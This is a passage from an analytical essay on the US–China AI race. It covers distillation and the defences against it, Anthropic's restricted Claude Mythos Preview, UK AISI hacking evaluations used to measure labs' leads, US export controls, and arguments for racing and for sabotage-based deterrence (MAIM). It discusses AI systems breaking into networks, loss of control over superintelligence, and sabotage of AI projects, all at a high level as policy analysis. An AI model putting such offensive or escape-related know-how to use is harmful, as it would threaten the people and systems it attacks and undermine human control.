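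There is good evidence that Chinese developers can do the rest of the work themselves. Epoch credits DeepSeek with new training and design methods, and Lambert judges from published research that Chinese companies are excellent at reinforcement learning despite their shortage of compute. Toner told the Senate that several other factors, some legitimate and some not, were at least as important as distillation. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing access would be a temporary setback, worse for independent companies than for giants with plenty of their own data.

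Late 2026 provided a rough test of that prediction. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reported in November that OpenAI and Anthropic had tightened their defences, and that Chinese releases such as Z.AI's GLM-5.5 were running late. However, new American rules restricted Chinese companies' use of foreign data centres at about the same time, so we can't tell from the delays how much each measure contributed.

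Anthropic says the rapid advances of these companies depend "in significant part" on American models. It has a commercial interest in that view and uses it to defend limits on chip exports. Lambert builds open models, so he has some reason to favor the opposite view. Distillation is probably a real help to Chinese developers but not the main source of their progress.

Even a modest effect could matter to a developer that relies on speed. The careful developer in the first section's example had only three months to spare, so it would have no margin left if distillation shortened its lead by three months. Rivals can't query a system that nobody outside the company can use, so the damage would come from their copying the earlier models it sold.

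### Why better locks don't help

The security levels in the previous section protect a model's weights, but distillers take its answers, which the developer sells. Epoch notes that about 4 billion tokens, or around 3 billion words, are enough to distil R1. The cap of one megabyte a second would delay a thief of the weights for almost two months, but it would let that much text out in about five hours. A cap tight enough to prevent that would also keep the developer from selling enough answers to stay in business.

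An AI company can try to control who buys access to its models. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so Chinese developers buy access from resellers that run large networks of accounts. One such network managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillers' prompts with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it. Anthropic has since tightened its identity checks for students, security researchers and start-ups, the groups distillers had most often posed as. These checks cost little to run, but they burden customers a company wants to attract and do little to stop a reseller that has genuine customers.

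Detection avoids some of that friction by looking for patterns across accounts, such as thousands of variations on one prompt. It will also flag some honest customers who use the model in bulk. The American agencies recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, so that the copied data is less useful. A wrongly suspected customer would then unknowingly pay for worse answers, which seems a serious drawback for a company that sells reliability.

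Hidden detection can reduce users' trust even when it works. Anthropic put code into Claude Code, its programming tool, that an employee later described as an experiment against resellers and distillation. After security researchers alleged that the code was meant to identify Chinese users, Alibaba banned the tool as high-risk software, according to Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba bans Anthropic's Claude Code*. Anthropic had little wish to keep Alibaba as a customer, but other customers may also wonder what the tool reports about them.

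Hiding a model's reasoning keeps the most valuable training data from copiers. Lambert thinks Google probably stopped showing Gemini's reasoning to users because it feared distillation. But hiding the reasoning makes it harder for people, including researchers, to check how a model reached its answer, and some researchers had built on Gemini's visible reasoning. The protection is also incomplete, since DeepSeek asked Claude to reconstruct its reasoning after answering.

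Restricted release is the only defence that cuts off the supply of answers, and it is by far the most expensive. A developer could keep its best model for its own staff, sell it only to customers it knows well, or offer it only inside its own products, with no API. In February Lambert thought no leading company would risk giving up its API soon.

A developer that stops selling access to its model may lose its lead, because sales pay for the compute and researchers that keep it ahead. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, put Anthropic's annual revenue at more than $65 billion and attributed its growth to coding and agentic work. But selling access also lets rivals copy the skills customers pay for. The paper found that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could already do many of the same tasks, so a developer may lose some of its income even if it keeps selling.

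A developer can soften the conflict by selling a smaller model and keeping the larger one it came from private. Outsiders can then copy only the model on sale, while the company uses the better one for its own research. But if a competitor offers its best model to everyone, customers will tend to choose it, so each company's restraint depends on what the others do. Outsiders also know less about the most capable systems when companies withhold them. To address this, Toner proposes that developers disclose the results of tests for dangerous abilities. Governments would then learn what a model can do without rivals getting thousands of its answers to train on.

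## Claude Mythos Preview: how long a withheld model stays ahead

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced its strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, but did not release it to the public. It gave the model to selected organisations so that they could repair their software before other people had an AI as good at breaking into it. A developer that meant to be careful was the first to have a dangerous ability and used its lead for defence, which is roughly the plan behind the case for speed. Mythos Preview is not superintelligent, so the episode can't show whether a lead would prevent a catastrophe, but it gives some idea of how long a lead lasts and how much defensive work can be done in that time.

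### What Anthropic withheld, and who got it

Anthropic's announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), said the model was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, flaws that let an attacker misuse software. In a few weeks it had found thousands that the software's developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been present for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to that machine. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

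AI companies have an interest in describing their models as powerful, so outside tests are useful. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. But the model started with access to the network, nobody was defending the network, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI therefore couldn't say whether the model could attack a well-defended system.

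Anthropic withheld the model because the company did not yet have safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs. It planned to try new safeguards on a weaker model first. Meanwhile, eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, used Mythos Preview to search their own systems for flaws, as did more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

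The restriction failed in a small way on the first day. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reports that a handful of people in a private online forum gained access on the day of the announcement and then used the model regularly. Fortune (2026) reports that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and that the group used information hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up, to guess where to find the model. The group reportedly did not use it for cyberattacks. According to The Next Web, Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the access extended beyond the contractor's systems.

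These reports contain no evidence that the group copied the weights, so Anthropic could in principle cut off their access, which it could not do to a thief with a copy. Still, RAND's third security level is supposed to stop insiders, among other attackers, and this group were hobbyists rather than a state agency.

Using the model for defence also made it harder to guard. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations, each with its own staff and perhaps contractors. A developer that uses its lead to help others defend themselves has to give many more people access to its model.

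### How soon others caught up

OpenAI matched Claude Mythos Preview on cyber attack tests in about three weeks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* describes AISI's finding that GPT-5.5 had reached a similar level and was the second model to complete The Last Ones. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, linked to the result on 30 April, 23 days after Anthropic's announcement, and noted that GPT-5.5 was already generally available. This lead is shorter than either Greenblatt or *AI 2027* gives the leading company.

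Anthropic may have kept a small advantage. AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It was also the first model to complete AISI's other network, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment.

Google's progress is harder to date. CAISI (2026), the American government's counterpart to AISI, noted in July that four publicly released models with private weights had completed The Last Ones, but that doesn't show when Google reached Anthropic's level. The same report, written jointly with AISI, is clearer about China. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, 100 days after the Mythos announcement, and planned to publish its weights later that month. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts.

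| Model | Date | Attempts completed | Average steps, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Mythos Preview, first version | April 2026, restricted | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | – |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.AI) | June 2026 | 0 of 10 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1 of 10 | 17 |

Ten attempts are too few to compare the success rates closely. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true rate from about 7% to 65%, and one in ten with a rate from under 1% to about 45%. The average number of steps is more informative, and by that measure Kimi K3 is close to Opus 4.6, a model five months older. On another test, in which models try to turn 41 known browser flaws into working attacks, Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run its own code on the target. The best models did so for 20 of the 41 on average. So a Chinese developer took 100 days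 to pass the first milestone, and matching Mythos Preview probably takes longer.

### Measuring a gap in months

A network test shows when somebody passes a milestone. AISI also measures the gap by matching an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, with an older closed model that has about the same score, then counting the months between their releases. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks and Opus 4.5, from November 2025, on simulated networks. This put the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten through most of 2025.

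If that lag also applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight equivalent would have appeared between early August and early November 2026. AISI warned against such a prediction because the models it had matched came out before the large jump in April. It also warned that its results cover only hacking. The gap may be smaller in commercial work, because Cloutier and colleagues found that Chinese models could already do many of the tasks customers pay for.

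CAISI uses a statistical method to estimate each model's ability from the tasks it solves. The estimates share a common scale, so models can be compared even if they were given different tests. A model 400 points above another has ten times the odds of solving a task, so if the lower model has an even chance, the higher one should succeed about 91% of the time. The estimates depend on the quality of the tests, and Kimi K3's score has a wide margin of error because it came from a single benchmark.

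How much a month of lead is worth depends on how fast the models are improving. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures ability by the length of the tasks a model completes 80% of the time, counted in the hours a human expert would need. In February AISI estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, a model that is t months ahead can handle tasks longer by a factor of

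$$2^{t/4.7},$$

which is 1.8 for a four-month lead and 2.8 for a seven-month lead. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both improved on the trend, so the same number of months may now represent a larger difference. The estimate is shaky at the top, however, since only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time.

### Models that outsiders can't see

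All these measures start from the day a model becomes public or an outsider tests it. Let D be the time between two such dates, for the leader and for its rival. Let a be the time the leader had its model before announcing it, and b the time the rival had its own before outsiders tested it. The real lead is then

$$L = D + a - b.$$

For Anthropic and OpenAI, D was 23 days. If Anthropic had Mythos Preview for six weeks before announcing it, and OpenAI had GPT-5.5 for three weeks before its test results came out, Anthropic's real lead would have been 44 days. If Anthropic had its model for three weeks and OpenAI had its model for eight, OpenAI would have been 12 days ahead. These lengths are invented, but a was certainly more than zero, because some partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks by 7 April.

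There is similar evidence about b. While its Astra model was still unreleased, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" level, which includes breaking into many well-protected real systems without human help. Axios reported in November 2026 that staff at both companies doubted whether their strongest unreleased models were safe to release. A developer therefore can't work out its lead from public test scores, and if it ignores its rivals' unreleased models, it will tend to overestimate how much time it has for safety work.

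Models with the same name can differ in capability. AISI tested two versions of Mythos Preview, and the newer one completed The Last Ones twice as often as the older one.

### A harder network, eight months later

After Mythos Preview, AISI began building networks that would be harder to beat. It spent five months designing, building and securing one of them, Zero Energy, with help from the security firm SpecterOps. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy had no deliberate way in. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed its design.

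On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both of these OpenAI models had broken into the network in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details:

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
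|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in its networks before. AISI had switched off their safeguards against hacking, so the public could not expect the same results. A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended, and again nobody was defending the network. With these reservations, the test is strong evidence of rapid progress. It doesn't measure OpenAI's lead, because AISI has not yet reported how other companies' latest models do on the same network.

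How quickly models improve matters more to defenders than which model is ahead. At the time of Anthropic's announcement, the best model sometimes beat a weakly defended network. A report 34 weeks later described two models that reliably beat a hardened one. An organisation that spent those weeks preparing for attacks at the level of Mythos Preview now has to prepare for considerably more capable ones.

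### The American government steps in

President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June that set up a testing system for the most advanced models. According to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, the order tells the national security agencies to build a classified test of hacking ability and to design a process for developers to ask whether an unreleased model is capable enough to be covered. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, adds that the order provides for government access up to 30 days before release and disclaims any licensing requirement.

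Ten days later, the government instead used export controls to stop two models. By then, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5, which the Brennan Center (2026) describes as the publicly accessible version of a stronger model, Mythos 5. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported the next day that Anthropic had cut off every customer to ensure it complied. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reported that the department lifted the controls after Anthropic added safeguards. Anthropic restored access on 1 July.

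*The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) reported that by the end of June OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was also waiting for government approval. Earlier, it had looked as if the government might be singling Anthropic out. The administration reportedly completed its framework in August but did not publish it. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only", and the Lawfare analysis also concludes that it works as a licensing system in practice.

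A government used powers it already had to take two of the world's strongest models off the market within about a day, which is encouraging for the case for governance. But an order like this is a poor substitute for an agreement. It kept Anthropic's customers from using the models for 19 days, most of the 23-day lead Anthropic had appeared to have in April, and for part of that time its competitors were free to sell theirs. Making OpenAI wait as well was fairer, but it didn't hold back Moonshot, which released Kimi K3 15 days after Fable 5 returned. And because the framework is secret, other governments can't check what American companies must do before a release.

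The order was also about foreigners' access, so it gave Anthropic's American staff no reason to stop using the models for research, which is a form of deployment too.

### What the lead was long enough for

Anthropic needed the time to develop safeguards as well as to help defenders. The May update of Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) said that no company yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models. Three weeks later Fable 5 was already in public use, and the government then wanted more safeguards. If the safeguards were good enough on 1 July, they were ready 85 days after the announcement. GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos Preview by then, after 23 days, but Kimi K3 did not pass its first milestone until 100 days had gone by.

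So the lead was too short to keep the ability from the public until Anthropic's safeguards were ready, but perhaps long enough for Anthropic to finish them before a Chinese model came close. The public versions of American models have safeguards too, so this doesn't make OpenAI an unsafe developer. Kimi K3 is more worrying, because its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the government tests, and anyone with the weights can remove them.

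Repairs went best where an organisation owned the software and had people to fix it. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version. In about a month, the partners found a total of more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated as serious.

Patching has been slow for open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. By 22 May Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws of all degrees of severity and knew of patches for 629, or 12%. That is at most about three patches a day since 7 April, and at that rate the remaining 4,458 would take another four years. Many may not need a patch, though, because Anthropic sent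 3,225 of the reports without an outside check and some are probably mistaken.

The security specialist Bruce Schneier objected early on, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures it wouldn't explain. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), Garrity, who works for the security firm VulnCheck, checked the records that Anthropic later published. Of the flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude called 91.5% serious and the maintainers only 51.3%. Anthropic's dashboard also showed 421 patched flaws, but its detailed list showed 202. Garrity still considers such models very useful for finding flaws. The number of patches is probably the best guide to what the project achieved, because it counts only flaws that somebody thought worth fixing.

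The episode led to new rules at Anthropic, which since October has offered security professionals three levels of access to its strongest models, with fewer restrictions for those who qualify. This is a reasonable way to help defenders without giving everyone the same abilities, but the rules bind only Anthropic.

It is harder to tell whether the lead prevented any attacks. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported in September that software makers were issuing patches at record rates and that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Defenders may have used the time well, or attackers may have been slow to take up the new tools. Dave Chismon of the NCSC expected attacks to grow, because defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can.

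*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that by November the NCSC was warning of an increase since September in attacks that use AI, and that cheap open models and illegal resellers of access had made these attacks easier. The attackers had other models and exploited flaws that their victims had left open for years, so withholding Mythos Preview could do little to stop them.

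## The proposal to win the race, and the objections

Judging by public test dates, Anthropic led OpenAI by 23 days in April 2026. People who argue for winning the race want a longer lead than this, with a group of democracies staying well ahead of China. They expect governments to help by keeping advanced chips from China.

### The case for leading

The best-known version of the argument is *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay by Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher. He thought superintelligence would give whoever had it a decisive economic and military advantage, and that China could still get it first. In his view, leading American companies treated security as an afterthought and were in effect handing China the secrets of AGI. He wanted them to secure their research as well as their model weights. He also predicted a government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, because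 he thought no start-up could handle superintelligence.

Aschenbrenner considered controlling systems much smarter than people an unsolved but solvable problem. He expected the danger of losing control to be greatest during an intelligence explosion, when AI systems rapidly improve their successors. He argued that a country barely ahead could not pause at that point without risking its lead, but one with a healthy lead could "cash in" part of it and spend the time on safety. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, his chapter on China, he added that only American leadership offered a realistic path to a nonproliferation regime, meaning rules that keep dangerous AI from spreading.

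The idea soon had official support. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed something similar in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). A coalition of democracies would get powerful AI first, use it to secure military superiority, and offer to share the benefits with countries that joined. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he imagined a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", millions of copies of a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. He thought this might be only one or two years away. Since each generation of AI can help build the next, whoever leads at that point may pull further ahead, and he wanted to be sure that the leader wasn't an authoritarian government.

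Amodei doesn't think anyone can stop the technology or even slow it substantially. If every company in the democracies stopped, he argues, authoritarian countries would carry on, and nobody can make them stop. He does think a slight slowdown is possible. Denying those countries chips for a few years would give the democracies a buffer they could use to build AI more carefully, while common laws and standards restrained the race among their own companies. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for these remedies than for its warnings.

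This is a better plan than asking one careful company to hurry. It lengthens the lead by slowing the rival, so the leader doesn't have to cut its own safety work, and it uses law to stop domestic companies from undercutting each other. It also offers the losers a share of the benefits. In an earlier essay, quoted in 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China’s Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important*, Amodei writes that the aim is not to deny China the scientific and medical benefits of powerful AI.

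The plan is most persuasive if China would refuse any agreement that others could check. In that case, holding back would only change who built superintelligence. If an agreement later became possible, the leader could still negotiate one.

### How chip controls would lengthen a lead

A developer with fewer chips has to run fewer experiments, train smaller models and use fewer copies of them. Amodei estimates that China is several years behind the United States in producing the most advanced chips in large numbers, and he expects the critical period for AI to fall within those years. He therefore says that refusing to sell chips and chip-making tools to China is perhaps the most important single measure.

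A developer that can't get more chips can still catch up by using them more efficiently. Suppose the rival has 1/k of the leader's compute, and that better methods divide the compute needed for a given result by g each year. The rival then reaches the leader's present level after

$$\frac{\ln k}{\ln g} \text{ years}.$$

If g is 3, a twofold shortage of compute delays the rival by about 8 months and a tenfold shortage by about 25. These figures are illustrative, but they may explain why advocates of controls care so much about the ratio. But Chhabra (2025) told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that Chinese companies use distillation to make up for their lack of compute. If distillation cuts the compute they need to a quarter, a tenfold shortage has the effect of a 2.5-fold one, and the delay falls from 25 months to 10.

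Actual lags have been shorter still. Anthropic outspent Zhipu more than tenfold on compute in 2025, yet Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was only four to seven months behind on hacking in AISI's tests. Distillation may explain part of the difference. Methods may also improve faster than threefold a year, and American companies use much of their compute to serve customers. Without controls the lag might have been even shorter, but a country's chip shortage is a poor guide to how far behind it is.

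Chip controls also limit what a government can do with stolen weights, at least if it wants to run many copies for research.

A common objection to export controls is that they push China to make its own chips. Amodei replies that China is determined to do so anyway, and that selling it chips in the meantime only speeds up its AI companies. He is probably right that sales would not make China give up its chip industry. But he concedes that the controls will work for a few years at most, after which China will have its own chips. If the safety work takes longer than that, the race will resume against a better-equipped rival.

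The American government has not applied the plan consistently. Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026) reported in January that President Trump was easing the ban so that Nvidia could sell its H200 processors to China. Amodei compared this to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. His company competes with Chinese developers, so he has a commercial as well as a principled reason to want controls. He has since written that measures such as chip controls and transparency laws "are not enough".

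### Whether racing makes rivals race

*Against racing to AGI* starts from the view it opposes, that each country does better by racing whatever the other does, and changes the payoffs one argument at a time. The table gives one country's payoff at each stage:

| Stage of the argument | Neither races | It races alone | Only its rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
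| A race is more dangerous than it looks | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| The prize is smaller than it looks | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Cooperation brings benefits of its own | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

Supporters of racing point out that researchers need advanced models to learn how to control them, so slowing down would slow safety work too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that a race leaves less time for safety work at every level of ability. If AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation before the next replaces it. Much safety research also consists of tests for danger, which are of little use if competition keeps a developer from stopping when a system fails them.

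Better safety methods wouldn't remove every danger either. Even if each AI did what its owner wanted, somebody could misuse it to seize power, a frightened rival could start a war, and competition could lead people to hand over more and more decisions to machines. Preventing these outcomes takes laws, negotiations and new institutions. AI can help with some of that work, but it can't make legislatures deliberate or governments come to trust each other as quickly as research moves.

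With the third row's payoffs, racing is no longer better than restraint in every case, but it is still the safer choice. Its payoff is the same if the rival holds back and higher if the rival races, so a country with any doubt about its rival should race. Restraint can be worth the risk only after the last change. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, the average payoff is then 5p for restraint and 3p + (1 − p) for racing, so restraint is better when p exceeds one third. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn readers to trust only the order of their payoffs, so the exact threshold means little. The case against racing still depends heavily on the benefits of cooperation, and they think many forms of cooperation need verification and enforcement to work.

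They take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. They think such certainty is unrealistic, partly because a country that races gives its rival a reason to race too. *Against Aschenbrenner* similarly argues that, by treating superintelligence as a matter of national security, *Situational Awareness* helps create the dangerous world it claims to describe.

In an interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei answers that both countries have enough economic and military reasons to continue, whatever anyone says about a race, and he expects them to do so unless there is very strong evidence of danger. This seems right about AI development in general, since companies would compete for customers even if no politician mentioned China. But governments still influence how secret the work is and how much safety they will give up to be first. Amodei is also more confident here than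 elsewhere. He criticises people who predict from first principles that AI will turn on humanity, yet his prediction that rivals will never agree to slow down also rests mostly on a general argument about incentives.

In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubted that an AGI race had begun, because governments were investing little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and many leading models were open. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) still found that China was not obviously racing. It cites the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who traces the claim that China is racing to superintelligence almost entirely to American sources, many of them in the technology industry.

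Some of that evidence has weakened because both governments tightened their control over AI companies in 2026. Two countries preparing to race would take similar steps, though China may just be protecting valuable companies. President Trump's declaration that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" is less ambiguous.

### How much the winner would win

The case for racing assumes that the winner gains a decisive strategic advantage, which Bostrom defined as enough superiority for complete world domination. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that whether the winner gains one might depend on the size of its lead. A country at level 30 of AI ability might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. The leader would also need factories to turn its designs into drones and other weapons, and robotics has progressed more slowly than software. Meanwhile, a rival could distil the leader's models or steal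 them.

An intelligence explosion could turn a small lead into a large one, as it does in *AI 2027*. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept this, but they argue that such rapid change also makes people more likely to lose control of the leading system. If that happened, no country would hold the advantage.

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman develop this into a general argument in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024). They maintain that the assumptions that make superintelligence worth racing for also make the race extremely dangerous. If superintelligence can defeat any army, a rival has reason to go to war before it is built. If it is powerful enough to overcome a hostile state, it may also overcome the people who built it. And if the winning country does control it, whoever gives it orders may no longer need the consent of voters, courts or soldiers.

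Someone who wants to race can reply that a system might be able to defeat an army and still reliably obey its owner. Aschenbrenner thought the control problem was solvable. But if control turned out to be easy, a rival's system would probably be controllable too. The race would then be less about preventing an unsafe deployment and more about who rules, which may be a good reason to want to win but is a different argument.

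Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, describe three kinds of danger in racing: the United States could lose; it could provoke a war, possibly a nuclear one; or humanity could lose control of the winning system. They observe that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so each government may overestimate its own strength and enter a crisis expecting to win. An AI-driven search for submarines and mobile missile launchers could also make a country fear for its nuclear deterrent and become quicker to launch, even if the fear were unfounded. They add that a race would raise the risk of war over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

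They also find a gap in Aschenbrenner's plan between building superintelligence first and overseeing a worldwide safety regime. The United States would have to build it without provoking an attack, and then either persuade China to accept its terms or disarm it without intolerable harm. During its four-year monopoly on the atomic bomb, the United States did neither with the Soviet Union. A superintelligent system would presumably be a more persuasive threat than a few dozen bombs. But a greater threat would also make it harder for China to believe that the United States will honour its offer to share the benefits once nobody can compel it to.

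A lead over China may not be enough. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most such projects lack the compute to be serious competitors now, but more efficient methods keep lowering the amount they need.

### Who would control the lead, and how they would spend it

Amodei shares some of the worry about power. He ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the greatest threat, followed by democracies with advanced AI, and his list also includes AI companies. Governments that turn on their citizens have always needed many people to carry out their orders, and some of those people may refuse. With AI, a handful of people might be able to run a drone army or watch an entire population.

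Amodei proposes banning governments from using AI for domestic mass surveillance or propaganda, having branches other than the executive oversee the most dangerous military uses, and watching AI companies closely. These are sensible limits, but a country would need them in place before anyone gained overwhelming power, and he acknowledges that existing safeguards are already eroding in some democracies. Current Affairs, an American political magazine, calls the underlying idea of an alliance of good democracies against bad autocracies shockingly simplistic. Even someone who thinks, as Amodei does, that a Chinese monopoly would be worse than an American one can find an American monopoly alarming. Aschenbrenner's government project is especially open to this objection because it would put the lead, the secrets and the army under one authority.

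The other doubt is whether a leader would use its lead to improve safety. OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on how to control superintelligence. *Against racing to AGI* notes that the company disbanded the team in 2024 and reportedly never kept the promise. Anthropic has a better record. It withheld Mythos Preview and reportedly delayed training a model so that it could improve security. The two cases suggest that such efforts depend on who is in charge and can end when they change their minds.

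A developer will find it harder to use its lead for safety work if it doesn't know how large the lead is. Suppose it needs six months for that work and is nine months ahead, but can't rule out that its rival is only three months behind. If it is determined not to lose, it will stop the safety work after three months. Locking down the companies makes this uncertainty more likely, because a country that hides its own progress encourages its rival to do the same, and then neither can tell how much time it has.

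A government could require the leading developer to spend the time on safety. Rendall and colleagues think the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be under control. If so, the case for speed lacks a government likely to impose that requirement. The administration suspended two Anthropic models in June 2026, which shows that it will sometimes put security ahead of speed, but the order did not stop the company's research.

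### Mutual assured AI malfunction

A rival that can't catch up may still be able to slow the leader down. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang base a strategy on this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that any major power that saw a rival approaching superintelligence would sabotage the project, for fear that the rival would either dominate it or lose control of the AI and cause a disaster. If every government expects this, none has much reason to start such a project. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They present it partly as a prediction, since they think AI projects are already fairly easy to sabotage.

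The sabotage would come in steps. A government would first spy on the project to learn how far it had got. It could then interfere covertly, for example by having an insider or hacker spoil a training run so that the failure looked like an ordinary fault. If that didn't work, it could openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre's computers, power supply or cooling. Its last resort would be to bomb the data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make these steps clear to each other in advance, to build large data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people, and to allow inspections that could make an attack unnecessary.

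Unlike nuclear deterrence, which threatens to punish a country after it attacks, MAIM threatens to stop an AI project before it succeeds. It therefore works only if the rival can see the project, has a believable means of stopping it, and can act in time. Suppose spies need two months to discover that a company has handed its AI research over to AI, the government needs one month to decide what to do, and a cyberattack takes two months to prepare. The rival then needs at least five months' warning. In Bostrom's example, the passage to superintelligence takes a year, with nine slow months followed by three fast ones. A sign that appears at the start of that year leaves plenty of time, but one that appears in the last three months comes too late.

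The rival would therefore have to act early, when the project might still look like ordinary commercial research. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over activity that seems harmless, and they expect many officials to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. That makes a preventive war less likely, but also makes the threat behind MAIM less believable. They don't rule out such a war, because the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and an intelligence explosion plainly under way might alarm a government just as much.

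Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the lower steps would be enough. Even in wars between countries with strong hackers, few cyberattacks have done severe damage to their intended target. A government-backed AI project would also have tight physical security and many AI systems searching its software for flaws. The two OpenAI models that beat the undefended Zero Energy network show how strong AI attackers have become, but a country behind in AI would presumably have to attack with weaker models than those protecting its target.

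The case for speed needs excellent security to prevent theft, but the same security would keep out an insider who might quietly spoil a training run. If hacking and covert sabotage failed, a rival determined to stop the project would have only missiles left. That could be disastrous if a government wrongly concluded that its rival was training a dangerous system in a particular building and fired on it.

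Hendrycks and colleagues' main defence is that sabotage, or the threat of it, costs a country much less than a race for superintelligence and is less likely to fail. They insist that missile attacks should be a last resort. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept part of this. They recognise that a race, like sabotage, could end in nuclear war, but they can't say which is more likely to.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise two further problems with MAIM that a comparison with racing doesn't solve. Deterrence is likely to be temporary, because better methods and chips will eventually let developers build dangerous systems without huge, conspicuous data centres. And countries that depend on sabotage might train their AI systems to outwit and overpower a human enemy, which seems a poor way to make them safe for people. But a few years of deterrence would give researchers time to improve safety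 methods and diplomats time to negotiate. For these reasons they are undecided about MAIM, but they recommend cooperation without reservation.

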